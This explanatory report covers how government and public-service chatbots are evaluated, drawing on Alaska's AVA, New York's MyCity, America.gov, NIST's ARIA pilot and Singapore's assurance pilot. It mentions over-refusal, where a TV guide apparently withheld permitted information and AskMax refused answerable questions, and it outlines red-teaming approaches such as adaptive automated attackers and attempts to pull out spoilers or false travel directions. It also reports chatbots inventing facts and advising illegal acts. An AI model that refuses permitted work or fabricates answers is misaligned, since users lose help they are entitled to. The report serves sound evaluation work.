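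The team had told the chatbot to use only the court's own material, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it recommended the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. A grieving relative could have wasted time trying to follow this up. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said that every model the team tried produced similar fabrications. Thomson Reuters reports that the team compared OpenAI and Anthropic models for accuracy and tone before launch.

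The team discovered the problem with tone only when people used the chatbot. Early versions offered condolences, and users said they were tired of hearing how sorry everyone was. The team removed most of these messages. An expert checking the answers for legal accuracy would have had no reason to object to the condolences.

To test accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then improved the responses, and the team repeated the test. The team later shortened the list because people had to review every answer, so running and grading all 91 took too long. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, reports that the shorter list had 15 questions, while NBC News reports 16.

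The short list included questions that AVA had previously answered wrongly, some complicated questions, and some basic ones that users would probably ask often. It is a sensible check for known problems after each update, but it is much less likely to reveal new ones. If a fault affected 5% of probate questions, a random set of 91 questions would have less than a 1% chance of missing it, while a random set of 15 would have a 46% chance.

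A perfect score would also be weak evidence. A chatbot that answered 15 random questions correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 18%, compared with about 3% for one that answered 91 correctly. AVA's true failure rate could be higher than either limit because LawDroid had used the test questions to improve the answers, and a chatbot can improve on those questions without getting better at others.

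The team could have kept the full list for major changes, such as a new language model, and used the short one for routine checks. It could also have swapped in some new questions each time. Both options take staff time, which the team had shortened the list to save. Automated judges cost less but often miss omissions, and Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, was particularly worried that incomplete answers could harm a family or an estate.

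By early 2026 the court had lowered its goals for the chatbot. Marz said the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could match the help court staff give, because some answers were still inaccurate or incomplete. The court released AVA in January 2026 as a source of legal information about probate.

On its question-and-answer page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System tells users that each response links to the web pages AVA relied on and that they should check them. The court keeps transcripts to improve the service and may invite an outside organisation to audit the answers. The transcripts would also be a good source of new test questions, since they show how bereaved people describe their problems.

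### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions using information from city web pages. About five months later, Colin Lecher, a reporter for the news site The Markup, tested it and found serious errors.

Lecher's article, *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), describes answers that would have led users to act illegally. The chatbot said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with government housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could stop accepting cash. A journalist could find these errors without tricks or technical skill by asking questions in plain language and comparing the answers with the law.

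The test showed that the chatbot could give dangerous answers to ordinary questions, but not how often it did so. An outsider also could not tell from the answers alone whether the documents, the search or the language model caused the problem.

The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and Mayor Eric Adams defended the decision to improve it while the public was using it. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut it down to save money.

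### America.gov in its first two days

The US government launched America.gov on September 29, 2026. The site's chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models to answer questions about government information and services. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that President Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

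Journalists soon noticed that the chatbot contradicted Trump on several subjects. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, for example, it replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the outcome. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) and *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describe how its replies varied over the next day.

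| Time | Who asked | Reply about the 2020 election |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, first test | Associated Press | No widespread fraud that changed the result |
| September 29, during Trump's launch speech | Associated Press | Refused to answer political questions |
| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Refused to give political commentary |
| September 30 | A colleague of Lotz in Arkansas | Biden won |
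| September 30, when Lotz's article appeared | Lotz | Biden won |

The wording of a question also sometimes affected the reply. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on other subjects. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on September 30 the chatbot still rejected the claim that inflation under President Biden had been the worst ever.

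Nobody outside the government has established why the replies changed. The headline on Weissert's report attributes the refusals to the White House, but the fact that the replies changed during the president's speech does not prove who or what caused it. An AFP report in The Straits Times said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

Experts suggested several possible causes to Lotz. David Nesting, a former government technology official, said factual questions about politics might fall close to the chatbot's limit for political content, so chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok might also treat the same question differently. Some replies might have been stored copies of earlier ones, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, also mentioned chance but said guardrails could be steering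 the answers towards the president's politics.

Any or several of these explanations could be right. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the guardrails, but it did not immediately respond. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics and found both correct and incorrect answers. Like the results from the political questions, these results apply only to the service as it was at the time of testing.

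### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to a particular combination of language model, instructions, documents, search settings and guardrails. If the operator changes one of these, the result becomes weaker evidence about the current service. Correcting one web page may affect only a few answers, while a new model can affect all of them. Chang and colleagues found that a newer version of ChatGPT can fail on questions that an older one answered well.

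GOV.UK Chat's designers built it so that they could switch to new models as they appear. Its 90% accuracy is a reasonable starting estimate after a switch, but the team has to measure accuracy again. AVA also needs retesting when its model changes. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, expects to check regularly as companies release new models and retire old ones.

Changes to a chatbot also make it hard for outsiders to confirm each other's results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, which covers audits of how chatbots handle false news claims, warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different answers. Companies adjust their models and guardrails, and a user's location, language or earlier conversations can also affect the reply. Failing to reproduce an error therefore doesn't prove that the first tester was wrong. LITRG advises people to take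 screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers, which would also preserve evidence of errors that later disappear.

A chatbot can give different answers on different days even if its operator has changed nothing. Suppose a chatbot with fixed settings answers a borderline question half the time and refuses otherwise. A reporter who asks once on Tuesday and once on Wednesday has a 25% chance of getting an answer followed by a refusal. If 20 people ask each day, and 18 get an answer on Tuesday but only 2 on Wednesday, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the result would not show who or what caused the change.

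The requests also have to be independent. If a site reuses stored replies for up to two hours, as America.gov can, 20 people who ask within a few minutes might all receive the same reply. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading their requests over the day and recording the exact wording, time and location of each one.

An operator can investigate much more directly by logging the model, instructions, retrieved passages and guardrail decisions behind every answer. It can then compare an answer from Tuesday with a refusal from Wednesday and find what changed. Publishing the date and nature of each major change would also help outsiders decide which earlier tests still apply.

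Live monitoring can detect some problems between tests. The Government Digital Service uses software to track GOV.UK Chat's performance and flag possible safety and quality problems for human review. Such software can easily detect a sudden rise in refusals, but a confident answer that leaves out an income limit is much harder to detect because it looks like any other answer. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag.

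When a team repeats its tests after a change, it should compare the answers question by question. Suppose a council's chatbot answered 90 of 100 test questions correctly before an update. If eight of those answers are now wrong and eight of the ten wrong ones are now right, accuracy is still 90%. But one of the new errors could be telling a 70-year-old with £9,000 not to apply.

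## One application tested in several ways

Most of the tests described so far used one method on one chatbot. If red teamers find more problems in a hospital's chatbot than users find in a council's, the reason could be the method or the chatbot. NIST's ARIA pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) separated the two by putting each application through fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing by ordinary users.

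### The ARIA scenarios

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. All of them conversed in text, but the entry rules allowed any underlying technology. The pilot therefore tested chatbots in general, and its results don't show whether citations work.

NIST used harmless tasks to stand in for serious risks. One example in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) is testing whether a chatbot can withhold facts about fictional characters, which requires no real person's private data.

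| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Access to dangerous or private information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a person's diet and preferences | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | False statements made with confidence |

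For the fixed prompts, a tester sent the same list of questions to each application in a scenario. The television list had three questions, the meal list eight and the travel list five. The meal questions included how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease.

Red teamers had instructions to make the application break each scenario's rules in either direction. In TV Spoilers, they could try to make it reveal a plot twist or withhold something harmless. In Pathfinder, they tried to get false travel information, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

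Field testers chose their own television series, diet or trip and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. They rated the information on scales such as "inaccurate" to "accurate". They also reported whether the information broke the scenario's rule, for example by conflicting with their diet, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

### Deciding whether an application broke a rule

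Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. NIST lists 1,582 annotations, of which 964 concerned risk, including whether the application had broken a rule. Four people made those 964 annotations, an average of nearly two per dialogue.

| Did the application break a rule? | Non-calibrated judgements | Calibrated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
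| Not decided, because of an earlier answer | 223 | None listed |

Annotators who reached this question in the non-calibrated set could not answer it 15% of the time (111 of 741). Some judgements required unusual specialist knowledge. For example, one fixed prompt ruled out spoilers after season 4, episode 22 of *Friends*, and the next asked about a character's love interests. To judge the reply, an annotator had to know which relationships began after that episode.

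The counts don't show how often two annotators gave the same dialogue the same label. When annotators did decide, they found a broken rule in 29% of the non-calibrated judgements and 18% of the calibrated ones. Calibration usually means annotators compare their decisions and agree on how to read the rules. If NIST's annotators did this, the new reading may have lowered the violation rate by more than a third. The two sets might also cover different dialogues, which would be enough to explain the difference.

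### Different methods, different risks

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results. NIST converted every label and questionnaire answer to a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The scores for red teaming and field testing are each the average of an annotators' score and a users' score. In field testing, the meal planner's annotators' score was 3.56 and its users' score was 2.03, which average 2.80. The fixed prompts have only an annotators' score because a script rather than a person sent them. The overall score is the highest of the three tests' scores.

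NIST published example scores for one application in each scenario.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful because each had a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore doesn't mean it is riskier than the travel guide.

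The method that produced the highest risk score differed from row to row. Fixed prompts produced the travel guide's lowest score but the meal planner's highest. A team that used only fixed prompts might have released the travel guide with few worries, even though its red-teaming score was four times as high.

Some of this variation comes from the scoring. Annotators answered the same five questions in all three kinds of test, about issues such as basic functionality, out-of-date information and broken rules. In red teaming and field testing, they also judged other qualities, such as whether the answer contained superfluous information. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a fairer comparison.

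| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The ranking of the three methods by how much risk they found stays the same for the travel guide and the meal planner, with field testing first. For the TV guide, red teaming found the most risk.

The TV guide's field-testing score was high because of its user rating of 5.00. This is the median of five ratings: 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy, and 0 for revealing spoilers. Using their mean, 3.33, would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, just below the red-teaming score.

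The separate ratings are more useful to a developer than either average. Users thought the TV guide was accurate and avoided spoilers, but found it only moderately helpful and complete. This could happen if, to avoid spoilers, the application also withheld information it was allowed to give, which is a form of over-refusal.

### Annotators and users

In field testing, annotators gave the meal planner a risk score of 3.56 and users gave it 2.03. The travel guide's scores were 3.06 and 1.67. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is not enough to conclude that users overlook problems that trained annotators notice, although the experiments on citations make this plausible.

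The annotators gave the meal planner its highest risk score, 7.42, for superfluous information, which the users' questionnaire did not cover. The travel guide and TV guide scored 7.41 and 7.42 on the same question, so this score hardly distinguishes the meal planner from them. The annotators' average for the meal planner on the five shared questions was 2.84, and the mean of the users' ratings was 2.46. Using only the shared questions for the annotators, and the mean instead of the median for the users, shrinks the gap between the two groups from 1.53 points to 0.38.

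Even similar questions produced numbers with different meanings. Users chose from four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", when asked whether the planner had given them information that conflicted with their diet. If NIST spaced these options evenly from 0 to 10, "disagree" counted as a risk score of 3.33. The meal planner's score on this question was also 3.33, so the typical user was reporting no conflict.

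Greenberg and colleagues discuss a larger gap between the annotators' 6.30 on the fixed prompts and the users' 2.03 in field testing. Users may have missed problems, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. Several of the meal prompts start with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which would make little sense if the application received them without the earlier messages. A developer could test this by sending the same eight prompts separately and then as one conversation.

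### What such a small pilot cannot establish

The pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application, there would be a 38% chance that none of them would encounter a problem affecting one user in 20 (0.95^19 ≈ 0.38). Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high score on the fixed prompts also came from small samples.

The overall score makes this weakness worse because it depends only on the highest of the three results. The meal planner would still score 6.30 if red teamers and users had found no risk. Taking the highest result is cautious, since good results on one test can't offset bad results on another. But it also means that one unreliable result can determine the score, and that adding another kind of test can never lower it.

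The scores also have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe applications, not to rank them. For the same reason, the pilot can't establish that red teaming generally finds more risk than fixed prompts, or that users are generally more lenient than annotators, but it gives examples of how much the choice of method can matter. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, for organisations planning similar evaluations.

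### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

NIST published scores for invented tasks. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications that organisations were already using or about to launch, but published no scores.

Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Thirteen of the applications used RAG. The organisers chose not to ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how companies test their chatbots, but not of how often those chatbots fail.

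Two firms tested AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval used an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to the chatbot's replies to try to draw out six kinds of harmful content, such as misinformation and hate. Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to invent types of traveller, then had a language model write large numbers of realistic and unusual questions those travellers might ask. It checked for offensive content, made-up answers and over-refusal. PRISM Eval's test alone would not have shown whether the chatbot refused harmless questions, such as where to check in.

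The AskMax test measured over-refusal as the percentage of refused questions that were within the chatbot's remit and answerable from the retrieved text. This percentage can be high even when few questions are wrongly refused. If a chatbot refuses 20 of 1,000 questions and 10 of those refusals are wrong, the rate is 50%, but only 1% of all questions were wrongly refused. If testers look only at the retrieved text, the measure also misses refusals caused by the search failing to find the right page.

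HealthHub AI, a Singaporean health assistant, was tested more narrowly. Its operator was most concerned about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, for example on mental health or alcohol. The testing firm AIDX used general content-safety benchmarks, and a points scale measured how well the chatbot blocked requests outside its policy. These are reasonable tests for that risk, but a chatbot could do well on them and still give the wrong interval between two vaccinations.

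Thirteen of the 17 projects struggled to find or generate suitable test questions. For a chatbot about road safety, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the chatbot's own source document. This is fast but, as in leave-one-out tests, any error in the document becomes part of the expected answer.

Testers also had to define their measures precisely. The AI Verify Foundation notes that "faithfulness" can mean that the source supports an answer or merely that the source does not contradict it. If the council's chatbot says that heating payments arrive within two weeks, but its documents don't mention timing, the claim passes only under the second definition.

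Most firms used a few hundred test cases. In a guest article for the foundation, Guardrails AI's co-founder wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA later repeated the figure in its guidelines. Ten thousand is too few, because that many random prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

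### From outputs to components

IMDA used lessons from the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies in the Starter Kit it published in January 2026. The kit's voluntary guidelines cover five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. An earlier version did not include biased decisions. None of the five covers failures in use, and the kit mentions trials with users only briefly.

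For each risk, IMDA recommends testing the application's outputs first and then its components. Output testing checks only whether the answer is acceptable, while component testing examines the steps that produced it.

Suppose the council's chatbot tells the 70-year-old with £9,000 in savings, "Help is open to people with savings below £6,000." This answer fails output testing because it omits the exception for people over 66. The engineers can then follow the exception through the logs to find where it disappeared.

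| In the stored page? | In the retrieved passages? | In the model's draft? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Source collection |
| Yes | No | No | Splitting, search or reranking |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model or its instructions |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A guardrail that changed the draft |

IMDA suggests scoring retrieval with precision and recall. For example, an answer might need two sentences from the page, the general limit and the exception. If the search returns five passages, one with the limit and none with the exception, precision is 1 out of 5. Recall is 1 out of 2 because the search missed the exception.

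The groundedness score doesn't count omissions, so it would be 100% whether the search missed the exception or the model left it out. Engineers have to check retrieval separately to find out which happened.

The engineers next test the model in isolation by giving it both sentences by hand and repeating the question. If the answer now includes the exception, they should work on the search. If the exception is still missing, the system has two faults, and repairing the search alone would leave the answer unchanged. The engineers might then abandon a repair that had worked.

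A third possibility is that the model answers correctly from the two sentences alone but fails when they are mixed in with dozens of irrelevant passages. IMDA recommends suspecting this when retrieval recall is high but the final answers are inaccurate. Giving the model fewer passages may solve the problem, provided the exception is still among them.

Engineers can test a guardrail by running a private copy of the system with and without it. If the exception appears only when the guardrail is off, they have found the cause.

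A real example is Changi General Hospital's application for summarising medical reports, which extracts key facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up according to medical guidelines. The testing firm Softserve at first compared only the final output with an expert's version. It then added two checks. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's, and the other put the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of rules, and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If the facts are wrong, the application misread the reports. If the facts are right but the recommendation differs from the decision tree's, it misapplied the guideline. Ordinary code made both comparisons, so they did not depend on an automated judge.

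Component tests can also reveal when a chatbot has retrieved irrelevant pages and given the right answer from its training.

These tests require more access and preparation than output tests. Four of the projects in Singapore's pilot lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application. Testers also need a list of the passages the search should have found for each question. Without that list, an automated judge can rate the relevance of the passages the search returned but can't detect missing ones.

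IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put correctness ahead of completeness, because users can ask another question if an answer is incomplete. This is risky for public services, because someone like the 70-year-old has no reason to ask another question after reading that the limit is £6,000. Completeness can come second only when the answer makes it obvious that something is missing.

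### Setting a pass mark

Deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to launch requires a pass threshold as well as test scores. NIST does not define thresholds for others, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*. IMDA gives guidance on choosing thresholds but also leaves the choice to each organisation, since a made-up fact matters less in a poem than in medical advice.

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can move them to fit the results. An organisation may adjust them afterwards if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard later in the process. This leaves some room to excuse a bad result, so the organisation should record the original threshold and the reason for the change.

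IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the test set for illegal content and the most dangerous subjects. For other risks, an organisation can set a threshold by comparing the chatbot with the staff who do the same work, with similar products or with its own previous version. A council could require its chatbot to be at least as accurate on benefit questions as its telephone advisers, but it would have to test the advisers too.

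Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. By default, at least 95% of the replies must be safe, which allows up to 80 unsafe replies on the full set. However, even one reply that gives harmful specialist advice or could mislead citizens must be investigated, whatever the overall score.

The number of prompts affects how much a pass means. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. On 100 random prompts, a chatbot that replies safely 93% of the time overall has about a 29% chance of reaching a 95% threshold by luck. Repeating the test with new prompts until the chatbot passes would make a lucky pass more likely.

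The council could sensibly require that the chatbot never tell people who qualify that they don't. One such answer in testing would then delay the launch, even if every other answer was correct.
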